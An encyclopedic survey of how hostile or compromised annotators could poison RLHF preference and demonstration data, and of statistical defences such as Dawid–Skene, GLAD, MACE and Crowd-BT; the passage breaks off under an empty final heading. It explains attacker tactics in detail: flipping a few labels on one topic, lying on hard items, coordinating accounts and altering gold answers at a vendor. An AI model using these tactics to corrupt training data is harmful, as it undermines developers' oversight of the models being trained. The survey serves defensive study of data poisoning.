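# Malicious and compromised annotators in the collection of preference and demonstration data

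## How human feedback is collected and who could corrupt it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, on people's judgments of its answers. Before this training, the model has learned only to continue text, and its replies tend to ramble. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes three steps. Developers first teach the model to answer questions. They then collect people's preferences between answers and use them to train a second program, the reward model, to score answers. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers score higher.

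People provide feedback by writing an answer for the model to imitate (a demonstration) or by choosing the better of two answers (a comparison). Anyone paid to do either is an annotator, whatever their job title (labeler, rater, tasker, prompt reviewer). Most annotators work through an outside company, called a vendor, rather than for the developer whose model they train.

An annotator who gives false judgments in order to change the model is attempting data poisoning. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) reviews earlier work, including many laboratory experiments in which researchers poisoned RLHF. Such experiments generally start with the attacker's data already in the training set. A malicious annotator employed by a vendor must first get past recruiters, tests and reviewers, and how hard that is depends on how the work is organized.

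### From the developer's request to the trained model

OpenAI's Project Lily is an example of how comparisons are collected. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026), a 404 Media article based on leaked documents, describes the program. The developer starts with a behavior it wants, in this case a chatbot that flatters users less and does not talk as though it were a person. It then writes instructions and buys the labor from a vendor, in this case Mercor. According to The Insider's *OpenAI платит людям-подрядчикам за чтение личных переписок пользователей с ChatGPT*, Mercor finds its workers through a recruiting firm called Crossing Hurdles, so two companies stand between OpenAI and the person doing the rating.

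The annotator sees a real conversation with the username removed. According to IBTimes Australia's *Inside Project Lily*, the annotator summarizes what the user was trying to do, then critiques several versions of the chatbot's reply and rates each from one to seven. OpenAI has not published what it does with the ratings. Lambert describes a simple conversion in which the best-rated answer becomes the "chosen" one and a lower-rated answer the "rejected" one. Most developers keep only which answer was preferred, even when annotators also mark how strongly they prefer it. Senior annotators check part of the work, the vendor delivers it in batches, and the developer trains the reward model on the data it decides to keep.

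The buyer does not keep all the data it receives. According to Lambert, a small contract costs about $500,000 and runs for six weeks with weekly deliveries, and the buyer expects to discard a larger share of the early batches than of later ones because of poor quality. He thinks millions of dollars' worth of such data never reaches a final model.

Demonstrations are collected in much the same way as preference data, but they contain more of the annotator's own work. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese-language feature on people who train AI, follows a worker under the pseudonym Katya from a LinkedIn advertisement by Crossing Hurdles to an interview with Mercor's AI interviewer, and then to a contract, a background check and monitoring software on her computer. She joined several hundred people who invented questions that a user might ask, wrote an ideal answer to each, and listed in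 detail what made it ideal. A single task took hours, and other workers then reviewed it. Nobody told Katya whose model she was training; managers said only "the client". In training, the model learns to predict the ideal answer word by word.

Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025) point out in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* that a hostile annotator who writes demonstrations composes the text itself, while one who compares responses can, in the most realistic version of the attack, change only which response is marked as preferred.

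The chain in the Lily example is one of many. *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers* (Arends, 2026) cites a count by the Dutch research center SOMO of almost 500 companies in AI data collection and labeling. Five large technology firms (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia) together use at least 30 intermediaries.

### How a comparison becomes a score

Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model of preference. It gives every answer a hidden strength, written as a score $r$, and makes the probability that a judge prefers answer A to answer B depend on their two scores:

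$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \text{with } \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The probability that one answer beats another depends only on the gap between their scores. Answers with equal scores have even chances, and with a gap of 2 the higher-scored answer wins about 88% of the time. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded verdicts as probable as possible by minimizing $-\log\sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$ over all the comparisons.

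A false comparison labels the worse answer "chosen", so training moves the scores in the wrong direction. The size of the gradient on the gap between the two scores equals the probability that the reward model had given to the opposite verdict, so a false verdict has the most effect where the model was most confident of the correct one. If the better answer leads by 2, a true verdict widens the gap with a gradient of 0.12, while a false one narrows it with a gradient of 0.88, about seven times as large.

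Suppose 100 people judge the same pair of answers and 90 prefer answer A. The scores settle at a gap of $\ln(90/10)$, or about 2.2. If ten of the ninety lie, the gap falls to $\ln(80/20)$, about 1.4, and if forty lie, it falls to zero. The formula that Kusaka and colleagues use for the best-trained language model multiplies an answer's probability before this stage by $e^{r/\tau}$ and rescales the result, where $r$ is the answer's score and $\tau$ sets how far training may move the model from its starting point. With $\tau = 1$, the ten liars reduce the advantage that training gives A over B from a factor of nine to four.

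Real data sets seldom contain 100 verdicts on one pair. The reward model scores an answer as a weighted sum of learned features, so a verdict on one pair changes the weights and therefore the scores of answers that nobody judged. A false verdict can distort other scores in this way, but honest verdicts on similar answers counteract it. Some developers skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons, a method called direct preference optimization. False verdicts can still corrupt the language model, since in theory both methods produce the same model from the same labels.

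### The standard checks

An entry test is an exam or interview that a person must pass before getting paid work. A gold question is a task whose right answer the developer or vendor already knows, mixed in with other tasks to see who gets it wrong. In redundant labeling, several annotators do the same task and a rule such as majority vote combines their answers. The agreement rate, which is how often two annotators give the same answer to the same task, is also used to measure quality. A reviewer tier is a group of senior annotators who check the other annotators' work.

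Every check except the entry test treats deviation as a warning sign, but deviation is not always error. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles an annotator may have. Annotators may answer as the developer would, supply evidence about a fact or about what a community believes, or, as representatives of the public, exercise some authority of their own over how a system should behave. Gold questions written by the developer suit the first role. Where annotators represent a population, Coyne argues, there is no reason to expect high agreement, and a check that removes dissenters removes some of the judgments the developer was paying for.

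Honest disagreement still follows a recognizable pattern. It occurs mostly on close calls and questions of value, and a person who holds a minority view will usually hold it a week later too. Bad instructions can also cause honest disagreement. According to Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses*, a Project Lily reviewer complained that the guidelines keep changing and often contradict themselves. Two conscientious people can follow such guidelines and reach opposite verdicts.

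### Five kinds of bad source

Careless annotators want to do the job and finish their shift, but they make mistakes through fatigue, haste or lack of expertise. These mistakes are more common on hard items and don't favor any side. Careless annotators would often answer differently if asked again after a rest, while someone with a real minority opinion would give the same answer.

Spammers want to be paid without doing the work, so they click at random, always pick the first answer, or have a chatbot do the task. Those who click blindly miss easy questions as often as hard ones, a pattern no sincere opinion would produce. Those who use a chatbot are harder to spot because the chatbot may well answer the gold questions correctly. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, quotes a contractor on OpenAI work who sees people let go for using chatbots "all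 the time".

An annotator with a political or commercial aim wants the model to speak well of a party, a product or a cause. This person has every reason to answer accurately on all other subjects. The few false answers concern the chosen topic and favor the same side, so they look very much like a sincerely held minority view. A single answer may be impossible to classify, but a series of them could expose the annotator, especially if several accounts favor the same side. Some opponents of AI would rather make a model useless than steer it. TechRadar's *Anti-AI activists want to corrupt the data models learn from* covers a movement that hopes to do this to ChatGPT and Gemini. An annotator with that aim would leave errors on every subject, more like a spammer.

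Annotators who deliberately vote for the worse answer distort Bradley–Terry preference data more than those who click at random. If 90% of honest annotators prefer answer A and a fifth of the pool clicks at random, A's share drops to 82%. If that fifth deliberately picks B, it drops to 72%. Random clicking can shrink a majority but cannot reverse it, whereas deliberate voting reverses this one once it passes about 44% of the pool. Attackers could reach that share more easily on a narrow topic, which few annotators may ever see.

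An impostor works on an account that belongs to somebody else. Most impostors presumably want a job they could not get under their own names, though a saboteur might want the account for its clean record. An impostor's errors don't fit the account's supposed owner. For example, work from an account accepted as a physician's may contain mistakes no physician would make, or its quality and style may change abruptly from one day to the next. A sudden change in quality is suspicious because a person's competence, unlike their opinions, usually stays the same.

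A compromised vendor is a different problem because it controls the checks on annotators' work. The company may fabricate work to save money, or an employee or intruder may alter files on someone else's behalf. That person could change verdicts after reviewers have passed them, then change the gold answers and agreement figures to match. The errors would be unrelated to the annotators' judgments, and the vendor's quality report would show no problem. A developer would see the difference only if it had a sample relabeled by people it chose itself.

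### What an attacker must manage

To change a finished model through any of these positions, an attacker has to gain access, control enough of the data, pass the checks, and have the effect survive training.

Unqualified applicants have a hard time getting hired. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* reports that applicants go through a video interview with an AI avatar, and that Mercor claims to accept only 1% to 2% of them. But the interview measures skill and fluency and has no obvious way to measure motive, so a qualified person with an agenda should do as well as one without. The pace of hiring also leaves little time for scrutiny. Katya signed the contract for her second job on a Sunday evening and joined the training call 45 minutes later.

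A lone attacker's main weakness appears to be how little of the data they control. Some OpenAI projects can include more than ten thousand contractors, according to a document that Cox obtained, and if they shared the work equally, each would supply about 0.01% of it. How much data an attacker needs to control is disputed. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* refers to a proof that an attacker who adds new comparisons may need a great many of them, and also to an attack that flips only a small, well-chosen subset of existing ones. The analysis by Kusaka and colleagues suggests that smaller numbers may be enough, particularly when the reward model has few features relative to the number of comparisons. In both that analysis and the subset attack, though, the attacker chooses which labels to flip across the data set. An ordinary annotator labels whatever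 the platform assigns, so coordinating many accounts, or gaining access at the vendor, would help an attacker far more than controlling a single account.

Reviewers on OpenAI projects look for repetitive wording, punctuation typical of chatbots, and work finished too fast, and they must not tell annotators what raised their suspicion. These signs are good for spotting spammers, but a careful annotator with an agenda shows none of them. The written critiques in Project Lily give reviewers some reasoning to read, whereas a bare comparison would show only which of two answers the annotator chose. However, Lily reviewers do not grade factual accuracy beyond flagging obvious mistakes, so an annotator who favored a subtly false reply might break no enforced rule.

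Corrupted feedback that gets through still has to outlast the rest of training, and the developer may discard the batch. Human verdicts also make up a shrinking part of the mix, since language models now generate and judge much of the data, and Lambert counts this synthetic data as essential to the leading models. Some stages use no human preferences at all. In group relative policy optimization, a program checks each answer against a fixed rule, such as whether code runs, so *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) treats that method as immune to poisoned preferences by construction. That immunity doesn't extend to work that no such rule can check, such as a financial analysis or advertising copy. AI companies have been paying professionals to write criteria lists for this work, like Katya's, and where such a list decides the reward, the person who wrote it can influence training.

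A limited search of news coverage and preprints, reaching to early October 2026, found no publicly confirmed case in which hostile annotators changed a deployed model. This is weak evidence that none has occurred, because developers seldom publish audits of their training data and a successful partisan attack would look like an ordinary quirk of the model.

The closest thing to a case comes from an anonymous contractor who has worked for various AI companies. The contractor told Cox that they sometimes chose the worst answers on purpose to sabotage training, and at other times chose at random. By this account, the contractor had no trouble getting access to the work. Whether the sabotage affected any model is unclear. Cox's article doesn't link it to a particular one, and the contractor doubted that it made much difference, since hundreds of other people were doing the same ratings.

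## Estimating each annotator's reliability without knowing the right answers

Gold questions test annotators only on tasks with known answers, but developers need annotators for tasks without them. When several people judge the same tasks, a developer can estimate each person's reliability from how often they agree with the others. Someone who agrees with the rest of the group 90% of the time is probably more accurate than someone who agrees 55% of the time, which helps the developer decide whom to trust when annotators disagree.

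Estimating each annotator's accuracy requires the right answers, which can't be worked out without knowing how accurate the annotators are. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, solved this problem for patient records, where several observers may record the same fact differently and nobody can check who is right. Most latent-truth models, which estimate the unknown answers and each annotator's reliability together, are based on their method.

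### The Dawid–Skene model

The model assumes that each task $i$ has a true answer $T_i$, which nobody observes, and that a share $\pi_t$ of tasks have the true answer $t$. Each annotator $j$ has a confusion matrix $C^{(j)}$, a table with a row for each possible true answer and a column for each answer the annotator might give. $C^{(j)}_{tk}$ is the probability that annotator $j$ answers $k$ when the truth is $t$. For a comparison between two responses, A and B, the table is two by two. An annotator who is right 90% of the time, whether the truth is A or B, has 0.9 in both diagonal cells, while one who always clicks A has a 1 in the A column of both rows.

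The expectation-maximization algorithm (EM) fits these tables to the recorded answers. It starts from a rough guess, often the majority vote on each task, and then repeats two steps.

The expectation step takes the current confusion matrices as given and computes the probability $\gamma_{it}$ that the true answer to task $i$ is $t$. It multiplies the share $\pi_t$ by the probability that each annotator would have given the answer they did, then rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1:

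$$\gamma_{it}=\frac{\pi_t\prod_{j} C^{(j)}_{t,\,y_{ij}}}{\sum_{t'}\pi_{t'}\prod_{j} C^{(j)}_{t',\,y_{ij}}}$$

Here $y_{ij}$ is annotator $j$'s answer to task $i$, and the product runs over everyone who judged that task.

The maximization step takes those probabilities as given and recomputes each confusion matrix:

$$C^{(j)}_{tk}=\frac{\sum_i \gamma_{it}\,\mathbb{1}[y_{ij}=k]}{\sum_i \gamma_{it}}$$

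The sums run over the tasks that annotator $j$ judged, and $\mathbb{1}[y_{ij}=k]$ is 1 if the annotator answered $k$ and 0 otherwise. The formula is a proportion in which each task is weighted by the current probability that its true answer is $t$. Suppose an annotator answered A, A and B on three comparisons, and the current probabilities that A is better are 0.8, 0.9 and 0.3. The estimated chance that this annotator says A when A is better is (0.8 + 0.9) / (0.8 + 0.9 + 0.3), or 0.85. The same step resets each $\pi_t$ to the average of $\gamma_{it}$ over all tasks.

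Each round makes the recorded answers at least as probable as before, and the loop stops when the estimates stop changing. It may stop at a solution that is only locally best, so researchers sometimes run it from many starting points. Dawid and Skene called the method "slow but sure". The data-labeling company Toloka now includes it in its software library, where the documentation page *DawidSkene* describes the same two steps.

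The method can estimate an annotator's reliability only if other people judge some of the same comparisons. An estimate based on ten shared comparisons will be poor.

### How much a vote counts

Suppose an annotator with an accuracy of 0.9 says that answer A is better, and two annotators with accuracies of 0.6 say B is. A majority vote picks B. If A and B were equally likely at first, the first annotator's vote multiplies the odds for A by 0.9/0.1, or 9. The other two votes each multiply the odds for B by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, for a combined factor of 2.25. The odds for A are then 9 to 2.25, or 4 to 1, so A has a probability of 0.8.

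On a logarithmic scale the votes simply add up, and an annotator with accuracy $p$ has the weight

$$w=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

An accuracy of 0.9 gives a weight of 2.2, an accuracy of 0.6 gives 0.4, and coin-flipping gives zero. Accuracies below 0.5 give negative weights. Someone who is right 20% of the time has a weight of −1.4, the negative of the weight for someone who is right 80% of the time, so their vote for B multiplies the odds for A by four. An annotator who is reliably wrong about a two-way choice is therefore as useful as one who is reliably right, as long as the developer knows that the annotator is usually wrong.

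Reversing a constant liar's votes works less well with more than two options. *Multicategory Crowdsourcing Accounting for Plurality in Worker Skill and Intention* (Kurve, Miller and Kesidis, 2013) describes an adversary who recognizes the right answer and picks at random among the others. With five options, such an answer rules out only one. Comparisons usually have two options, so constant lying is easiest to undo there. The contractor who told 404 Media about sabotaging comparisons would have had an accuracy below one half if they submitted only deliberate errors and random choices. Given enough overlapping verdicts, Dawid–Skene would have reversed those votes.

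A competent attacker therefore has reason to lie rarely. Suppose a skilled annotator who would otherwise be right 90% of the time reverses the verdict on 5% of comparisons, all on one topic. Their overall accuracy falls only to 86%, and their weight to 1.8. On the chosen topic, their vote multiplies the odds for the wrong answer by about six, which is more than enough to outweigh two honest colleagues who are each right 60% of the time. If the only other vote comes from an honest colleague who is right 90% of the time, the correct answer's estimated probability is only 59%.

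Kurve and colleagues also describe a "crafty" adversary, who answers easy tasks correctly and gives wrong answers on harder ones that they could have solved. Their experiments cover only the simple adversary, who lies whenever they know the answer. One remedy would be to estimate each annotator's accuracy separately for each topic, but that requires enough overlapping verdicts on every topic, and the topics that attract a partisan may have too few.

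### Difficulty, guessing and comparisons

A Dawid–Skene confusion matrix describes an annotator's average behavior over all tasks, easy and hard alike. GLAD, which Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues, in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, developed for labeling images, adds a difficulty for each task. The probability that annotator $i$ is right about task $j$ is

$$P(\text{correct})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_i\beta_j}},$$

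where $\alpha_i$ is the annotator's ability and $1/\beta_j$ is the task's difficulty. An annotator with an ability of 2 is right 88% of the time on a task of difficulty 1 and 55% of the time on a task of difficulty 10. A negative ability describes somebody who can tell the two answers apart but reports the wrong one, through malice or a consistent misunderstanding.

Whitehill and colleagues simulated fifty labelers and 1,000 images, half of them hard. Every labeler was right about the easy images. On the hard ones, good labelers were right 95% of the time and bad labelers 54%. Majority voting got 11.2% of the images wrong, Dawid–Skene 8.4% and GLAD 4.5%. The paper reports 25 good labelers for every bad one, but error rates that high make sense only if there were 25 bad labelers for every good one. The easy images distort Dawid–Skene's weights by raising a bad labeler's average accuracy to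 77%. A good labeler's vote then counts as much as about three bad labelers' votes, when on hard images it should count as much as about eighteen.

Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk judged whether 160 photographed smiles were genuine. GLAD matched expert judgments on 78% of the photographs and majority voting on 72%. The researchers then added up to 750 simulated labels that tended to be the opposite of the correct answer. GLAD reversed these labels automatically and stayed accurate, while majority voting's accuracy fell steeply. This was a crude attack, though. A more careful attacker could partly hide by lying on hard tasks, because an error on a hard task lowers the estimated ability less than an error on an easy one.

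*Learning Whom to Trust with MACE* (Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2013) presents a model for detecting spammers. The model gives each annotator a probability $\theta_j$ of being trustworthy on any given task. A trustworthy annotator reports the true answer. Otherwise, the annotator guesses according to a fixed personal habit, such as always choosing the first option, regardless of the truth. On three language data sets with expert answers, the estimated trust correlated with annotators' real accuracy at about 0.9, compared with 0.73 to 0.81 for simple agreement with other annotators.

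Hovy and colleagues also point out that agreement is a flawed measure, because dropping the annotator who disagrees most always raises the agreement rate, however good that person's work. Repeating this until only one annotator remains would produce perfect agreement. A vendor that reports high agreement may simply have removed the annotators who disagreed.

On a balanced two-way choice, MACE cannot represent an annotator who is wrong more often than right, because it assumes that an annotator with trust $\theta$ is right with probability $\theta + (1-\theta)/2$, which is never below one half. It therefore gives a habitual liar a trust near zero and discards their votes, whereas Dawid–Skene or GLAD would reverse them. Discarding the votes is good enough against sabotage, but it wastes the information they contain.

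Crowd-BT carries the idea over to comparisons. Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, took the Bradley–Terry model and added a reliability $\eta_k$ for each annotator:

$$P(k \text{ prefers A}) = \eta_k\,\sigma(r_A-r_B) + (1-\eta_k)\,\sigma(r_B-r_A).$$

With $\eta = 1$ this is the ordinary model, with $\eta = 0.5$ the annotator chooses at random, and with $\eta = 0$ the annotator reverses every verdict. If A scores 2 higher than B, an annotator with a reliability of 0.9 prefers A 80% of the time, and one with a reliability of 0.2 only 27%. If the answers are equally good, every annotator prefers A half the time, whatever their reliability, so verdicts on close pairs reveal little about the annotator. *Bayesian Decision Process for Cost-Efficient Dynamic Ranking via Crowdsourcing* (Chen, Jiao and Lin, 2016) also treats some pairs as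 more ambiguous than others and some workers as more reliable.

Because Crowd-BT gives each answer a score, it can check an annotator even if nobody else judged the same pair, as long as the answers also appear in other pairs. That suits ranking a fixed set of documents or images. But developers usually generate new answers for each conversation, so few answers recur and Crowd-BT loses much of this advantage.

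### Honest crowds and their mirror images

All these models multiply the annotators' probabilities together, which is correct only if annotators make their errors independently given the true answer. Honest annotators violate this assumption when they share a weakness, such as a taste for longer answers, or consult the same chatbot. Ten copies of one judgment with an accuracy of 0.6 should count as odds of 1.5 to 1. A model that treats them as independent gives them odds of 58 to 1, enough to outweigh an expert whose vote is worth 9 to 1. Colluding annotators create such correlated errors deliberately.

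The recorded answers also don't show whether the annotators are telling the truth. The three annotators with accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6 would produce the same patterns of answers, with the same probabilities, if every true answer were reversed and their accuracies were 0.1, 0.4 and 0.4. For example, if A and B are equally common as true answers, the probability that the first annotator says A and the other two say B is 0.09 in both cases. Statisticians call this label-swap symmetry. Because of it, collecting more answers cannot show whether the crowd is honest or lying.

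The models resolve this with the assumption that annotators are better than chance on average. Starting EM from the majority vote makes the assumption implicitly. Whitehill and colleagues make it explicit with a prior on ability under which roughly one labeler in six is adversarial. The estimates get worse when the assumption is wrong. When Hovy and colleagues simulated pools dominated by annotators who guessed or always chose the same option, MACE did worse with a prior on annotator behavior than without one.

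A few gold questions can settle which version is right, and GLAD and MACE accept them. Kurve and colleagues also use gold questions, but they require that honest experts write the answers and that annotators not know which tasks are gold questions. A corrupt vendor could violate both conditions.

The symmetry also weakens the remedy of estimating accuracy separately for each topic. If hostile annotators cast most of the votes on a narrow topic, they will appear reliable in a separate estimate for that topic, and the honest annotators will appear unreliable. A pooled estimate avoids this by including everyone's votes on other topics, but it also lets hostile annotators build a good record on those topics and then exploit it on this one.

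### When there is no right answer

There may be no right answer to whether a chatbot should reply briefly or at length, as there is to whether a photographed smile is genuine. Suppose ten annotators agree on 80% of comparisons, and on the other 20% seven always prefer the brief reply and three always prefer the long one. A latent-truth model will estimate that the seven are almost always right and the three are right about 80% of the time, and it will assign near certainty to the brief reply as the true answer on every disputed comparison. Given the same votes, the Bradley–Terry model would give the brief reply a lead of $\ln(7/3)$, about 0.85, which preserves the fact that three people in ten disagreed.

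The three dissenters have the same record as an attacker who lies on a fifth of the tasks. If the disputes covered more than half of the comparisons, the model would give the dissenters negative weights and count their opinions as votes for the other side.

This kind of disagreement is common in safety data, and part of it is stable. The *PluriHarms* (2026) data set was built to capture it by having people in the United States rate how harmful requests to an AI system would be. Predictions tailored to each annotator were significantly more accurate than predictions based on the consensus, which could not happen if the disagreement were only noise. However, the data cover only the United States and the English language.

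### Reliability weighting in alignment data

Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, applied Dawid–Skene to the comparisons used to train language models. They describe the hidden "true preference" in their model as a statistical summary of conflicting judgments, not an objectively correct answer.

The method converts each annotator's verdict to A is better, B is better, or a tie, then runs the EM loop with a three-by-three confusion matrix for each annotator. It drops the comparisons whose most probable true answer is a tie and uses the rest for direct preference optimization, weighting each by how much the reliable annotators agree. Under the published formula, the weight ranges from 0.5 for an even split to 0.88 for unanimity, so an evenly split comparison still counts more than half as much as a unanimous one.

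The main data set, MultiPref, has 10,461 comparisons from 227 annotators, with four verdicts on each comparison. The second, HelpSteer2, does not identify its annotators, so Huang and colleagues treated each position in the list of verdicts as if it were one person. They trained small versions of Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, both from 2024, and scored them by how often their answers beat an older GPT-4 model's on two benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2 (with a correction for length) and Arena-Hard. The table gives the win rates for the Llama model trained on MultiPref.

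| Training data | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Unweighted votes | 35.6% | 43.7% |
| Unweighted votes, low-confidence verdicts removed | 36.1% | 45.2% |
| Agreement weights without reliability estimates | 35.8% | 42.5% |
| Reliability estimates without agreement weights | 37.5% | 45.4% |
| Full method | 38.3% | 46.6% |

Most of the gain comes from the reliability estimates. The gains were larger with another training method, SimPO, where the Qwen model's AlpacaEval score rose from 73.1% to 80.1%. The Arena-Hard score fell slightly in two of the other Qwen runs.

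Much of the method's benefit may come from throwing out contested comparisons rather than from finding bad annotators. It classed 29% of the MultiPref comparisons as ties, against 12% under unweighted voting, and on HelpSteer2 the share rose from 12% to 32%. Huang and colleagues tested this explanation by removing verdicts that annotators had marked as unsure. This helped less than the method did, but it removed only 4% of the verdicts. Annotators disagreed, for example, about responses to a request for good ways to keep food warm, where people can reasonably want different answers. A model trained on the remaining comparisons learns little about such questions.

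The reliability scores averaged 0.65 on MultiPref, where 1 is perfect, and a few annotators scored below 0.4. Most of these low scorers had labeled too few comparisons for a stable estimate, so a vendor that dismissed everyone below 0.4 would mainly have dismissed newcomers. The experiments included no planted attackers, so the win rates measure how well the method handles ordinary disagreement rather than its resistance to sabotage, which simulated attacks test more directly.

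### What happens when the inconsistent annotators go

Some teams prefer removing unreliable annotators to reweighting them. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, show how much that choice can matter. They argue that people answer questions on which they have no opinion, so many recorded preferences aren't preferences at all. In PRISM, a data set of rated conversations, one annotator saw the same exchange of greetings three times and scored it 10, 50 and 100.

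PluriHarms measured the inconsistency of each annotator's harm ratings, which run from 0 to 100. It grouped the requests by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and compared how much a person's ratings varied within a theme with how much they varied across random sets of that person's ratings. The more consistent half of the annotators rated requests 13 points more harmful on average. The paper reports that removing the inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of the requests.

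The paper's appendix gives smaller counts. In simulated panels of five annotators, 17 verdicts flipped when the panels came only from the consistent half, and 11 when they came only from the inconsistent half. PluriHarms has 150 requests, so 17 flips would be about 11%. The two counts add up to 28, or 18.7%, which suggests that the headline figure combines flips from two opposite filters. Even at 11%, a decision about data cleaning changes the category of about one request in nine.

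The cleaned labels may not be better. The requests within a theme differ in severity, so an annotator who rates a mild request far below a severe one will look less consistent than one who marks everything about self-harm as dangerous. The filter may be removing careful or more permissive annotators along with inattentive ones. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves a reward model. They also found no separate cluster of bad annotators that a developer could remove, and demographic and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency.

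One recommendation is to give annotators some of the same tasks twice, spaced well apart, and compare each person's answers with their own earlier ones instead of with the majority's. The suggested rate is 5% to 8% of each person's tasks, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. In one example, a 5% repeat rate adds $250 to a $5,000 project. Someone with a settled minority view would pass this test, though they might score poorly against the majority. A partisan who always favors the same side would also pass.

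## Redundant labels and reviewer tiers: what developers report and what they can stop

Dawid–Skene and related methods need several labels for the same comparison, but developers have usually collected only one. OpenAI trained InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, on the work of about 40 contractors. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) reports that most comparisons received only one label because of cost. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon et al., 2020) describes an earlier OpenAI project that also usually collected one label per comparison, in order to cover more comparisons.

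### What developers have published

OpenAI screened candidate annotators for InstructGPT by comparing their judgments with those of its own researchers. Candidates flagged sensitive text, ranked model answers, wrote replies to delicate prompts and listed the topics on which they felt able to recognize sensitive speech. The researchers looked for about 75% agreement with their own flags and rankings and a writing score of 6 out of 7, but these were soft cutoffs and the final choice was subjective. They also hired a second group from the same vendors without screening, to see whether the finished model suited people who had not trained it. The screened annotators agreed with one another 72.6% of the time and the unscreened ones 77.3%. The groups may have judged different material, but screening evidently did not produce an unusually uniform team.

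Anthropic chose not to filter workers by agreement. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai and colleagues (2022) guessed that people who wrote well and held interesting conversations would also judge answers well. They spot-checked workers' writing and banned a small number for very poor work. When they measured agreement afterwards, workers matched Anthropic's researchers only about 63% of the time. According to Coyne, the companies differed because OpenAI wanted annotators to extend its researchers' judgments, while Anthropic mostly let annotators decide for themselves what "helpful" meant.

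About 20 workers in Anthropic's pool produced some 80% of the data, an average of 4% each. A hostile member of that group would have controlled a far larger share than the 0.01% that an average contractor supplies on a ten-thousand-person project. However, Anthropic's researchers corresponded with the workers they kept, which would be impractical with ten thousand.

Meta used a longer series of entry tests. *Llama 2* (2023) describes a timed exam in grammar, reading and writing, then 42 questions on sensitive topics and ranking, with an 80% pass mark. In a third test, candidates had to match the Meta team's preferences on more than 26 of 31 questions. Finally, they wrote at least six answers, which staff graded by hand. Like Mercor's interview, these tests measure skill rather than motive.

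Meta collected preferences for Llama 3 in six rounds and asked annotators to improve the winning answer after choosing it, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The edited answer ranks above both originals, so the annotator writes part of the top-ranked text on these tasks. Meta also analyzed data quality and gave annotators feedback.

Public accounts that give pass marks and agreement rates mostly date from 2023 or earlier. Newer details tend to come from leaks, as with Project Lily, or from academic data sets. Coyne finds that technical reports often give only partial justification, or none, for choices about annotators. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) note in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that the data sets open to analysis do not reliably identify the annotator behind each verdict and often lack logs showing who received which task. Without that information,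 nobody outside the developer or vendor can calculate an individual annotator's agreement rate.

### What an agreement rate of 73% means

In the summarization project, annotators agreed with one another 72% of the time and with OpenAI's researchers 73% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Agreement depends on how the task is worded. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), annotators agreed 61.7% of the time when asked for one overall preference, but 69.0% on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety when they judged the two separately.

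Annotators in the summarization project agreed with the researchers 73% of the time, which would be their accuracy if the researchers were always right. But the researchers also agreed with one another only 73% of the time. If everyone, researchers included, was right about 84% of the time and made mistakes independently, any two people would agree about 73% of the time, which is consistent with both figures.

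### How far a majority vote protects

Suppose 5% of annotators are hostile and the platform assigns tasks at random. Hostile annotators then hold a majority in 0.73% of panels of three and 0.12% of panels of five. If 30% are hostile, they hold a majority in 21.6% and 16.3%, respectively. Annotators who coordinate to get onto the same panels would hold a majority more often.

These figures overstate the benefit of redundancy, because they count only panels where hostile annotators outnumber honest ones. Honest annotators also make mistakes, and a hostile vote can turn those mistakes into a majority. If each honest annotator is right 73% of the time and errs independently, a panel of three is right 82% of the time. If one member always votes for the wrong answer, the panel is right only when both of the others are, which happens 53% of the time. If honest annotators are right 84% of the time,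 the two figures are 93% and 71%. In both cases, a panel of three with one hostile member does worse than a single honest annotator.

When 5% of annotators are saboteurs, about 14% of three-person panels include at least one. Average panel accuracy falls from 82% to 78%, a loss of about 4.5 percentage points before rounding. That is six times the 0.73% of panels in which saboteurs hold a majority. Panels of five lose about as much, going from 87% to 83%, and single labels go from 73% to 69%. Redundancy makes the data more accurate with or without saboteurs, but it does not reduce the accuracy lost to them.

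Real panels also gain less than the theory predicts. Stiennon and colleagues found that taking the majority of three annotators raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%, but it would have reached 81% if the annotators' errors were independent. Errors by the researchers could explain some of the shortfall. Annotators may also share mistakes, which voting cannot remove. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose, as a hypothesis to test, that stressful working conditions could push many annotators' judgments in the same direction.

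Training a reward model provides some of the benefit of voting without repeated labels, because the model learns from many single verdicts on similar answers and averages out some of the individual mistakes. At Anthropic, the largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the workers who labeled its training data did. In OpenAI's summarization project, excluding the workers with the lowest agreement did not improve the reward model. Developers who worry only about honest mistakes therefore have good reason to label more comparisons once each instead of labeling the same ones repeatedly.

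### How long a hostile annotator can hide

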